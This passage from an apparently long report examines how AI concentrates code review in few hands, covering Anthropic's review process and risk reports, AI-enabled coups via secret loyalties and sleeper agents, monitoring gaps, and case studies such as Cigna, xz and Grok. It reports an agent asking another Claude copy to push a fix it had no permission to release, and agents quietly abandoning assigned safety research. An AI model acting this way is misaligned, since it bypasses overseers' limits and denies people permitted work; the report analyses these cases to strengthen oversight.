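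The fall in human contributions could later leave fewer people to take over from those who approve changes now, because projects usually find new maintainers among their regular contributors. But Xu and colleagues measured contributions, not the number of potential reviewers, and a project might lose many casual contributors without losing anyone who would have stayed. Rahman and colleagues cite another study, by Afroz and colleagues, which covered 294 projects and found that the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged was 18% lower than expected without AI.

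*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. Decisions tended to come faster when AI agents took part, especially when an agent began the review or several took part, but the quality of review did not improve. Projects may use agents more on simple changes, which could explain some of the extra speed.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues conducted the largest survey of reviewers. They also did the interviews with 24 developers that produced the remarks about coworkers who rubber-stamp pull requests. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and they say they studied their own company. Between July 29 and August 21, 2026, they emailed 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code, and received 2,590 usable responses.

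Newman and colleagues found that 56% of respondents felt more drained by review than before AI-assisted programming, while 24% disagreed. When asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Houck describes earlier research which found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on it, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week.

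Seventy-one percent of respondents agreed that they now concentrate more on matters such as design and purpose when reviewing, and 14% disagreed. This may be a better use of an expert's time if software reliably catches the smaller faults. But half said that review had become less useful for learning new ways to program, and 28% disagreed. A company that relies on a few experts needs other people to learn from reviewing, and these answers suggest they may be learning less.

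People who used AI to help them review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The tools may still help, since developers with the most to review have the strongest reason to use them, and their heavier load could hide a benefit. A fair test would compare the same people before and after they started using the tools, or assign the tools at random. Newman and colleagues conclude only that AI review alone is not enough to solve the problem.

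The response rate was 9%, and 6% of those invited finished the survey. Exhausted reviewers may have been keen to complain or too busy to reply, so they could be overrepresented or underrepresented. Respondents also saw different sets of questions, so the figures on how the work has changed, for example, come from 322 people. The researchers invited only people who had posted a comment in the previous six weeks. This excluded anyone who approved everything silently, so the survey may miss the worst rubber-stamping.

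A smaller survey suggests that the reviewer's load depends on how well the author prepares the change. Rahman and colleagues questioned 239 practitioners with code review experience in 31 countries. Respondents wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and remain responsible after the merge. When these were missing, respondents were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change. They did not reject pull requests simply because AI had written them. An author who understands the code can therefore spare the reviewer work that would otherwise fall on a few experts. These findings come from survey questions and scenarios, and a reviewer with forty changes waiting might be less demanding.

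LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, has also surveyed developers, but a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. That company benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers can't cope. The answers may still be true, but the sponsorship is a reason to give more weight to surveys without such a sponsor.

Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to label the claims in 3,100 public blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions, then worked out by hand how the claimed causes and effects fitted together. Their central idea is that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the expertise of a team's reviewers and on how the team organises review. They built this theory from opinions and present it for others to test. Their sources over-represent early adopters and vendors, and AI may have written some of the posts.

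### Separating concentration from volume

Company records and developer surveys both show that AI has put review under pressure. The records measure queues and numbers of approvals, but not how attentively people review. The surveys suggest that many people now read less thoroughly than they would like, but don't measure how many faults they miss as a result. A reviewer may be tired and still catch the important faults, or feel confident and miss some without noticing.

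None of these studies separates the effect of concentrating review from the effect of having more to review. At the company with the productivity target, the volume of work, the number of reviewers and the use of AI review all changed together. Chen and Stratton compare firms by when they adopted AI, not by how evenly they share reviews. The code-owner study comes closest, because adopting a list changes who reviews without necessarily changing the amount of work, but it did not measure faults. To separate the two effects, the surveys would need to link each person's answers to their share of approvals.

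Companies could test this with records they already have. A company could choose teams with similar workloads and add qualified approvers to some of them at different times. It would calculate each team's effective number of reviewers every month and trace later incidents back to the code changes that caused them. Comparing teams before and after the approvers were added would show whether spreading out the approvals made a difference. The new approvers would have to know the code about as well as the old ones, or the test couldn't separate the effect of concentration from that of expertise.

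Such a test would need a lot of data because serious faults are rare. If 1% of changes cause an incident under concentrated review, and spreading out the approvals changes this to 1.5% or 0.5%, the company would need several thousand changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if some teams are much more prone to incidents than others. The company that He and colleagues studied produced almost 200,000 pull requests in 28 months, so a mid-sized business could run such a test.

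## What AI companies disclose, and the argument about capture

Only the companies can run that test, because they hold the approval records. Outsiders have to rely on what each company publishes about its own review. This reliance matters most for AI companies, because the code and data they approve shape how their models behave for every user. Anthropic has published a description of how it reviews code, and in February and August 2026 it published risk reports that assess how its models might contribute to a catastrophe.

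### How Anthropic reviews its code

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a process in which Claude does most of the reading and people step in at chosen points:

1. Before a team starts coding, Claude reads its design and looks for security weaknesses. If Claude rates the risk as low enough, the team can approve its own project.
2. Claude writes the code under security guidelines and checks for vulnerabilities as it goes. When an agent finds a new kind of bug, the company adds a rule against it.
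3. Claude's specialised review agents read each pull request and have to write a proof of anything they report. Conventional scanning tools check the code too. Further tests check basic rules, such as that one user can never read another's data, and can trigger a manual review.
4. The next step depends on the code's risk tier, a class based on how much harm a fault could do. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. In others, Claude can approve and merge changes.
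5. Anthropic logs each automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes.

A new AI reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where a person has to approve its comments until staff trust it.

Human approval has stopped at least one change that nobody had asked for. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults and sometimes writes a fix, but has no permission to release one. After a model upgrade, this agent contacted another copy of Claude on Slack and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that the company should limit what each agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on the agent's instructions.

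Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code. Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026) cites a securities filing that puts Claude's share of code contributions at over 90%. The two figures may not count the same things, because Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

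Anthropic also looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. This is good evidence that AI review adds something, because the engineers who wrote the code had missed these bugs. It's much weaker evidence that AI review could replace people, because the estimate leaves out bugs that people caught before they could cause an incident. Suppose human reviewers had caught 80 of 100 bugs and the other 20 had caused incidents. The AI would catch about seven of the 20, but we wouldn't know how many of the 80 it would catch, so working alone it might find 30 of the 100 bugs or 85 of them.

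### Who approves what

Clinton writes that engineers own "final approval", but also that Claude reviews and merges some code. Both can be true if people approve changes to critical code and software approves the rest. Clinton doesn't say what share of changes falls into each group, how many people approve changes, or what fraction of automated approvals people check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the company's code review. This inference is plausible given the amount of code.

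The August report gives one figure for human attention. Software monitors what agents do inside the company, filters out likely false alarms and passes the most worrying records to researchers, who read about 50 a week. Mowshowitz writes that the filter reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but that in two cases it also lost most of the true ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending this monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents. If the company has not also added readers, people will see a smaller share of what the monitors flag.

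Some other companies have published part of this information. Clinton cites Intercom, a software company that approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, but that figure does not measure how many people approve the rest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), no rival of Anthropic had published anything comparable about its own safeguards by August. In October, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

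A useful disclosure could be as short as three numbers for each risk tier: how many changes the company merged, how many of those a person approved, and the effective number of reviewers. It could also include how many people can change the tiers or switch off a check, which the effective number of reviewers doesn't count. Publishing these numbers without names would give attackers little help.

### A safety conclusion based on 16 people

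Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated as "very low" the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that AI able to do research by itself could advance AI or weapons faster than anyone could manage. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests were no longer informative. The rating therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains.

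The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

Five of the 16 initially chose something higher. Anthropic contacted them and reported that, on reflection, they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model's abilities. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any pressure they felt could only push the result toward lower risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

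METR also criticised the survey's wording, because the title revealed that it concerned a safety threshold and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately, because its earlier trials had shown how badly developers estimate AI's effect on their work.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

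METR classed the survey's coarse answers as a significant issue and its small sample as a minor one. Asking more people would not have fixed the coarse answers, because even with 160 respondents, "below 50%" would have covered everything from a remote possibility to nearly even odds. The survey needed a better question, and the public learned this only because an outside reviewer pointed it out.

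METR's independence as a reviewer had limits. Anthropic decided which internal documents METR could see and had the right to veto publication, though it did not use the veto and removed nothing from the review. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August report.

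### One setting and 133 million exchanges

The other example concerns classifiers, the programs Anthropic uses to screen conversations so that its models don't help anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models, according to The Next Web. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside companies vetted these people, and Anthropic says many of those companies could not have screened out a dangerous applicant.

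The cause was a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of which conversations the classifiers had flagged. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the gap to a shortage of reviewers. Extra reviewers might not have helped, because they would have had no flagged conversations to read. Somebody needed to check that the flags were still arriving, for example by sending a test conversation that should have triggered one.

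After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses.

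For almost everything else, the verdict depends on Claude. If Sonnet 5 missed a cleverly disguised request, staff had no reason to read it. Anthropic's other argument, that most of the conversations were too short to give a weapon-maker much help, does not depend on the search.

The company wrote its February report while the gap was open and did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also believes the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sensible, because a company can spread its approvals among hundreds of people and still have a setting that one person can change and nobody checks.

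### The argument about capture

Nobody had to corrupt a reviewer for the survey to mislead or the classifiers to stay off. The argument about capture concerns what someone could do on purpose at a company where AI had taken over most of the work. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can do a growing share of the work of building AI, usually at lower cost than people, so fewer people will take part in it.
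2. Each person who drops out is one fewer who could notice wrongdoing, refuse to help with it or report it.
3. The fewer people who remain in control, the fewer an outsider has to bribe, threaten or replace, and the more there is to gain from doing so.
4. A very small group, or one person, could therefore come to decide how widely used AI systems behave, with nobody in a position to object.

Review can become concentrated in a few hands without anyone seeking power. Skilled engineers are expensive, and a company that keeps people involved in every step may fall behind one that doesn't. Trusting the present leaders doesn't help much either, because whoever captures or replaces them would take over the same control.

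Anthropic said in the August report that its models could not yet replace its whole research staff. In one of its tests, CoBench, a model must find the causes of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that a model Anthropic keeps for internal use solved 62.8%. The company thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its researchers. The figures date from July, and the test does not measure how well a model chooses what to work on.

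However, people can stop being involved in work without leaving the company. One employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* recalled that colleagues used to help each other with small tasks, such as getting a script to run, and that each favour created "a little mutual awareness". They now ask Claude instead. The favours weren't designed as oversight, but they let people see what their colleagues were doing. Without them, a company could double its staff and still have fewer people who know about any given project.

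An improper order could be much more likely to be reported if more people see it. If each person who sees it has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 88% with 20 people and 19% with two. That difference may also deter a leader from giving the order. But colleagues don't decide independently. They may share a loyalty to the leader or a fear of losing their jobs, and a leader can choose whom to involve, so 20 people who all follow the same manager may offer little more protection than two.

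The claim that fewer people are easier to capture is true for conspiracy but not for theft. A spy who wants to steal a model may need only one person with access, so adding people makes theft easier by giving the spy more targets, as in the earlier model, where an attacker could choose among corrupt reviewers. A chief executive who wants to change the company's main model to serve the executive's own interests needs everyone who sees the change to help or keep quiet, and each extra person makes that harder.

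### Secret loyalties

The most serious conspiracy of this kind is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users and obey the law while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how one might spread. A chief executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. No other human sees the order. Those models pass the loyalty on to the generation they build. Eventually the armed forces buy models that pass every security test, and those models help the executive seize power. They would not have to control the whole army, because past coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the others from intervening.

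The first step could look like an ordinary business decision. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore follow unethical orders if they are legal, which might include an order to insert a secret loyalty.

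Such an order would have to change code, training data or a model's instructions. When people build and review the models, several of them would probably see even a small change. In a process like Anthropic's, the executive would need an approver's help if the training code is in a risk tier that requires human approval. But an executive who can move the code to a tier that software approves might not need a human accomplice. Clinton doesn't say which tier Anthropic's training code is in or who can move it.

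The technical evidence supports only part of this scenario. Researchers have trained test models, called "sleeper agents", to hide a goal until they can act on it, so a model can conceal something its makers trained into it. That doesn't show that a loyalty would survive several generations of models, or that one person could plant it unnoticed. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that such a coup would need AI far more capable than any that existed then, able to surpass top experts in fields such as weapons design and cyberattack. AI has advanced a great deal since, but Anthropic's assessment of its own research staff suggests that the first step, replacing all the engineers, was not yet possible in July 2026.

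An AI model loyal to one person could do serious damage without a coup. While advising companies, officials and voters, it could favour that person's interests slightly in millions of answers, each of which might look reasonable. This would require much less capable AI than a military takeover, and it would be harder to notice.

Forethought recommends that developers audit their models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and have several independent groups test whether models follow their published rules. It also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections. Those that depend on other organisations would be harder to remove.

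### AI auditors

AI could also replace some of the scrutiny that the departing staff provided. A company with abundant AI labour could have AI read every log, code change and training file, which no human team could do. Anthropic plans something like this for when its models can automate research. Mowshowitz quotes its goal of "eyes on everything", which means keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders.

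Anthropic has already tried AI scrutiny on a small scale. Before publishing the August report, it gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. Claude called the draft candid and largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a safeguard the draft relied on had failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was unusually informative about how its models behave. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but left the incident out.

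These criticisms were useful, and a person would have needed far longer to search the same records. But the public saw the criticisms only because Anthropic chose to publish them. An employee who found the same omissions could have gone to a regulator or a journalist. An AI auditor can replace that employee only if someone outside the company's leadership receives its findings and the leaders can't secretly change its instructions.

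The auditing model also must not share the loyalty it is checking for. A company that audits a secretly loyal model with a copy of the same model will probably learn nothing. A model from another company would be a much safer auditor. Models from different companies often make the same unintended errors, but they are unlikely to share a loyalty that one company's chief executive planted.

AI workers might also refuse improper orders, as people sometimes do, and Forethought recommends training research models to refuse to insert secret loyalties. Claude has already declined part of a task, in a safety experiment described in the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026). Several agents were searching for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One became uneasy, stopped looking for new methods and wrote its decision in a notebook that the agents shared. Other agents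 did the same. The automatic scores still looked normal, and nobody opened the notebook for three days.

Those agents were obstructing legitimate safety research, so their behaviour is poor evidence that a model would refuse the orders it should refuse. A leader who controls a model's training might also be able to remove its refusals. The episode is better evidence that a few supervisors who rely on summary scores may know little about what their agents are doing.

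### More overseers or a trusted few

Automation could also bring more people into oversight. When AI lets each person supervise more work, each supervisor becomes more valuable, and a company may want to hire more of them. Records from software companies give this some support. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the number of reviewers grew by half, and the firms in Chen and Stratton's study moved labour from coding to review. This growth may be temporary, because companies will have less reason to hire supervisors once AI can do the supervising too. These reviewers also check ordinary software, such as billing systems, so having more of them doesn't mean more people can see how a company trains its next model.

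Some companies may instead prefer a small group of trusted people, and Anthropic's experience with contractors supports that preference. In the August report, the company acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors and gained access to models without the biological safeguards. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Giving fewer people access would have reduced both risks.

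However, Anthropic learned about the stolen key from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. It then cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes. A company that limits who can use its models still benefits when other people can notice and report misuse.

Security can also be a pretext for restricting access to AI. Forethought warns that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the most powerful AI "on security or productivity grounds". From outside, a rule that keeps out spies looks much like one that keeps colleagues from seeing what a leader is doing. Checking whether the rule also restricts the leader helps distinguish the two. Forethought wants developers' security to hold against their own senior executives.

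Anthropic requires two people to approve access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, according to rud.is. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to take a model, but it offers less protection against a chief executive who can dismiss both approvers, unless one of them answers to somebody else. Anthropic's current security standard does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, and the company says no leading developer can do so yet.

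## Case reports of approval that failed

Five well-documented cases show how approval can fail. Only one, an unauthorised change to the instructions of the chatbot Grok, involved modern AI. The insurer Cigna used much simpler software to select claims for refusal, but its doctors were in a similar position to people who approve AI output in bulk. The other three cases, from two open-source projects and a drug laboratory, involved work that people did themselves and are included for comparison.

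### Cigna's batches of denials

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with the news service The Capitol Forum, described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied claims. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. The software pays the claim if Cigna accepts that combination and otherwise sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer can deny it on medical grounds.

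Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A company spreadsheet listed how many each doctor had handled, and three doctors accounted for about 264,000. If the spreadsheet and the total cover the same two months, as seems likely, the work was divided roughly like this:

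| | Denials in two months | Share | Time at 1.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest doctor | 121,000 | 40% | 40 hours |
| Second doctor | 80,000 | 27% | 27 hours |
| Third doctor | 63,000 | 21% | 21 hours |
| All others | 36,000 | 12% | 12 hours |

The effective number of reviewers was therefore about 3.5, however the other doctors divided the remaining 12%.

The concentration, though striking, probably wasn't the main problem. At the average pace, the busiest doctor's denials took about one working week out of two months, so even with other duties, that doctor could probably have spent longer on each claim. The process didn't call for more time because, according to the former employees, the doctors saw no patient records.

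Even if ten doctors had split the 300,000 denials evenly and done nothing else for two months, each would have had about 41 seconds per claim, too little for careful review. At five minutes per claim, the work would have kept about 74 doctors busy full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle".

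Before PxDx, the cost of review limited the number of denials. Processing one could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small claim. Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that this would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. Cheap software had made it worthwhile to produce thousands more decisions that needed review, much as AI agents now do with code.

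One of the patients affected was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. In 2021 a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the ground that the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

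Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% of those 300,000 denials led to appeals, Cigna would have received about 15,000 appeals and no feedback on the other 285,000 denials. The true error rate is therefore unknown. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee pointed out in May 2023 that about 80% of appealed denials of advance approval in some of Cigna's Medicare plans were overturned. But those denials came from a different process, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

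Cigna disputes this account of PxDx. According to its public response, the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and denies less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. Cigna says that these denials come after patients have been treated, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients.

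These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, the software checked about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them. That may have been convenient for patients and doctors, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the other 300,000, where the law or the patient's insurance plan may have required a doctor's judgement.

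Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that medical directors did make the decisions, because they used the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It would have let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plans' plain language.

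This ruling interpreted the plans and did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. At that stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure. It dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits, and it dropped three of the six patients from the rest of the case because Cigna presented unchallenged evidence that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims.

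In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative figure. It said its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, Cigna's coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

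As of August 2026, the California court had not yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were questioning witnesses, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that the patients ask the court on October 29, 2026 for permission to sue on behalf of other policyholders, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

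Four states passed bills in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny care as medically unnecessary, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws, several of which forbid insurers to deny a claim or request based on AI alone. Iowa's law, for example, lets AI do the first review of a request for advance approval but not serve as the sole basis for denying it.

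A rule of that kind might not have stopped PxDx, because Cigna could argue that its software isn't AI and that a doctor approved every denial. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) avoids the first problem because its final text applies whatever tool the insurer uses, though earlier drafts concerned AI, according to the American Medical Association. The law, which took effect after June 30, 2026, requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial on medical grounds and exercise independent judgement.

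That comes much closer to requiring doctors to examine a claim rather than just sign the denial. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many denials one doctor can sign. To enforce it, a regulator would need records like Cigna's spreadsheet, which the public saw only because somebody gave it to journalists.

### The maintainer of xz

The attack on xz, a file compression program that many Linux systems depend on, began with a maintainer who had too little help. Lasse Collin had maintained xz largely alone since 2009 as "an unpaid hobby project", and he decided which changes went in. About ten people were active in the project's chat channel, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025).

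In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless change. More changes followed, and Collin began to accept them. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses the project's emails and code to reconstruct the attack that followed.

In April 2022 a person calling themselves Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's changes was taking too long. Collin had already accepted four others. In May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether a related version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow, said "my resources are too limited", and mentioned that Tan might take on a larger role.

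The complaints became harsher in June, when Kumar wrote that the project would make no progress until it had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he was still interested but had "longterm mental health issues" and other difficulties. A week later Kumar accused Collin of choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, then used it as a reason for him to hand over control: "its important to be aware of your own limits."

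By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Tan was merging changes directly by December and published a first release in March 2023. Many of the addresses behind the complaints never appeared elsewhere on the internet, so they were probably fakes created to pressure Collin. Nobody has publicly established who was behind Tan.

Przymus and Durieux found that Tan did most of the project's maintenance in 2023, such as handling translations and looking after its automated tests. The Intercept (2024) reported that, as co-maintainer, Tan could also add code without anyone else's approval. In February 2024, more than two years after that first harmless change, Tan published a release containing a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers.

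A second reader of the shared code might not have seen the whole backdoor, because part of it was only in the release packages that Tan prepared. Tan's position also made warnings less useful. Google's automated tests of xz sent their bug reports to Tan, at Tan's request. When people at the software company Red Hat started seeing errors in March, Tan published a supposed fix along with a new version of the backdoor. Newcomers then urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt that release.

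Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on database software and had no role in xz, discovered the backdoor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported noticing that remote logins to some Debian test systems were using a lot of processing power. After investigating, he privately warned Debian and other Linux developers on March 28, about five weeks after the first harmful release.

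By then the backdoor had reached test versions of the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora, but not most computers that run Linux. Przymus and Durieux say luck helped Freund find it. Tan was preparing for a Red Hat release planned for the end of April, so the backdoor could have spread much further if it had gone unnoticed for a few more weeks.

Collin took back control, checked Tan's past changes and published clean releases on May 29, 2024. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), said that Tan had never had access to the project's main website or the copies of the code stored there. This made recovery easier. A long-standing contributor to xz and to a version of Linux became the second maintainer.

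When Collin added Tan as a second maintainer of xz, he gave an attacker full control without reducing anyone's power to do harm, because each maintainer could approve changes alone. Finding a second maintainer is the obvious advice for a project like xz, and if its bus factor was one, adding Tan would have appeared to raise it. Requiring a second approval would have made Tan's work harder, but it would also have doubled the reviewing in a project whose maintainer already couldn't keep up. If Collin had stepped down, as the complaints demanded, another of the attacker's false identities might have supplied the second approval.

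No AI was involved, but Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could simplify attacks of this kind. Most of the attacker's effort probably went into two years of competent, useful work. Current coding agents could reduce that effort because they can write good contributions to many projects at once, and they could also write the complaints.

### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, a single unapproved edit changed how Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered people across the social network X. The edit was to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a developer writes for a chatbot and that users normally don't see. On May 14, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's pay.

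In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, instructing it to give a particular answer on a political subject. xAI had a review process for such changes, but said that whoever made this one had bypassed it. The company did not name the person or say how many of its employees could have done the same.

Having more approvers at xAI would not have prevented this, because an employee who could change the prompt without them would still have had control over all Grok's replies on X. The edit would not have appeared in the records of proper approvals.

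xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not alter them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The second promise addresses the cause most directly, provided that the software enforces it and that no administrator can switch it off unnoticed. Publication allows outsiders to read the instructions, but they have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

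xAI had already had a warning in February 2025, when users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction, but three months later someone could still change the prompt without review.

Reviewing the prompt also covers only some of the ways Grok can go wrong. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a software update that had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours, not an employee evading review. A company can enforce approval of every edit and still release a harmful one if the approvers don't foresee what it will do.

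Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok's answers were obviously out of place. They would have been much less likely to notice a slight, consistent bias like the one a secretly loyal model might show.

### Annie Dookhan's drug tests

The chemist Annie Dookhan worked from 2003 to 2012 at a state laboratory in Boston that tested suspected drugs for the police. She certified to courts what a substance was, and prosecutors could use her certificates to obtain convictions. She was one of many chemists there, but she reported several times as many tests as a typical colleague, so a large share of the laboratory's results depended on her.

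Dookhan achieved this partly by skipping tests. She later admitted to investigators that she had sometimes identified samples by sight. The laboratory's procedure should have caught this, because a second chemist used a machine to confirm the first chemist's result. But Dookhan prepared the material that went into the machine. When its result contradicted hers, she sometimes added a known drug to the sample so the next result would match.

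Two people therefore worked on each sample without providing two independent checks, and the second chemist could do everything correctly and still confirm a false result.

Dookhan's unusually high output had made some colleagues suspicious for years. In 2010 a supervisor audited her paperwork and found nothing wrong, but Dookhan had written those records herself, and the supervisor did not retest any of her samples. High output doesn't prove misconduct, but a few retests might have settled the question.

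In June 2011 staff found that Dookhan had taken about 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out. Managers stopped her from testing, but the full extent of the problem came out only in 2012, after the state police took over the laboratory and colleagues described what they had seen. The governor closed the laboratory that August. In 2013 Dookhan pleaded guilty to charges that included tampering with evidence and obstructing justice, and was sentenced to three to five years in prison. In 2014 the state's inspector general blamed poor management and supervision for letting her misconduct continue.

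Prosecutors could not reliably tell which of Dookhan's results were sound. After a ruling by the state's highest court in 2017, they dropped more than 21,000 drug cases, and the court dismissed the convictions. Many of the people convicted had probably possessed the drugs, and many had already served their sentences.

The damage therefore extended to Dookhan's honest work. A company that discovered a corrupt or careless approver would likewise be unable to rely on anything that person had approved. It could at least review the code again, whereas the police had often destroyed the drugs. But the amount of work to review would grow with the approver's share of approvals. If one person had approved 40% of a company's changes over several years, the company might need to re-examine all of those changes while also keeping up with new ones.

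### The end of ingress-nginx

The maintainers of ingress-nginx had too little help for too long, though nobody corrupted or deceived them. The program is an add-on to Kubernetes, open-source software that companies use to run programs across many computers. It directs incoming internet traffic to the right program, so a flaw in it can expose everything behind it.

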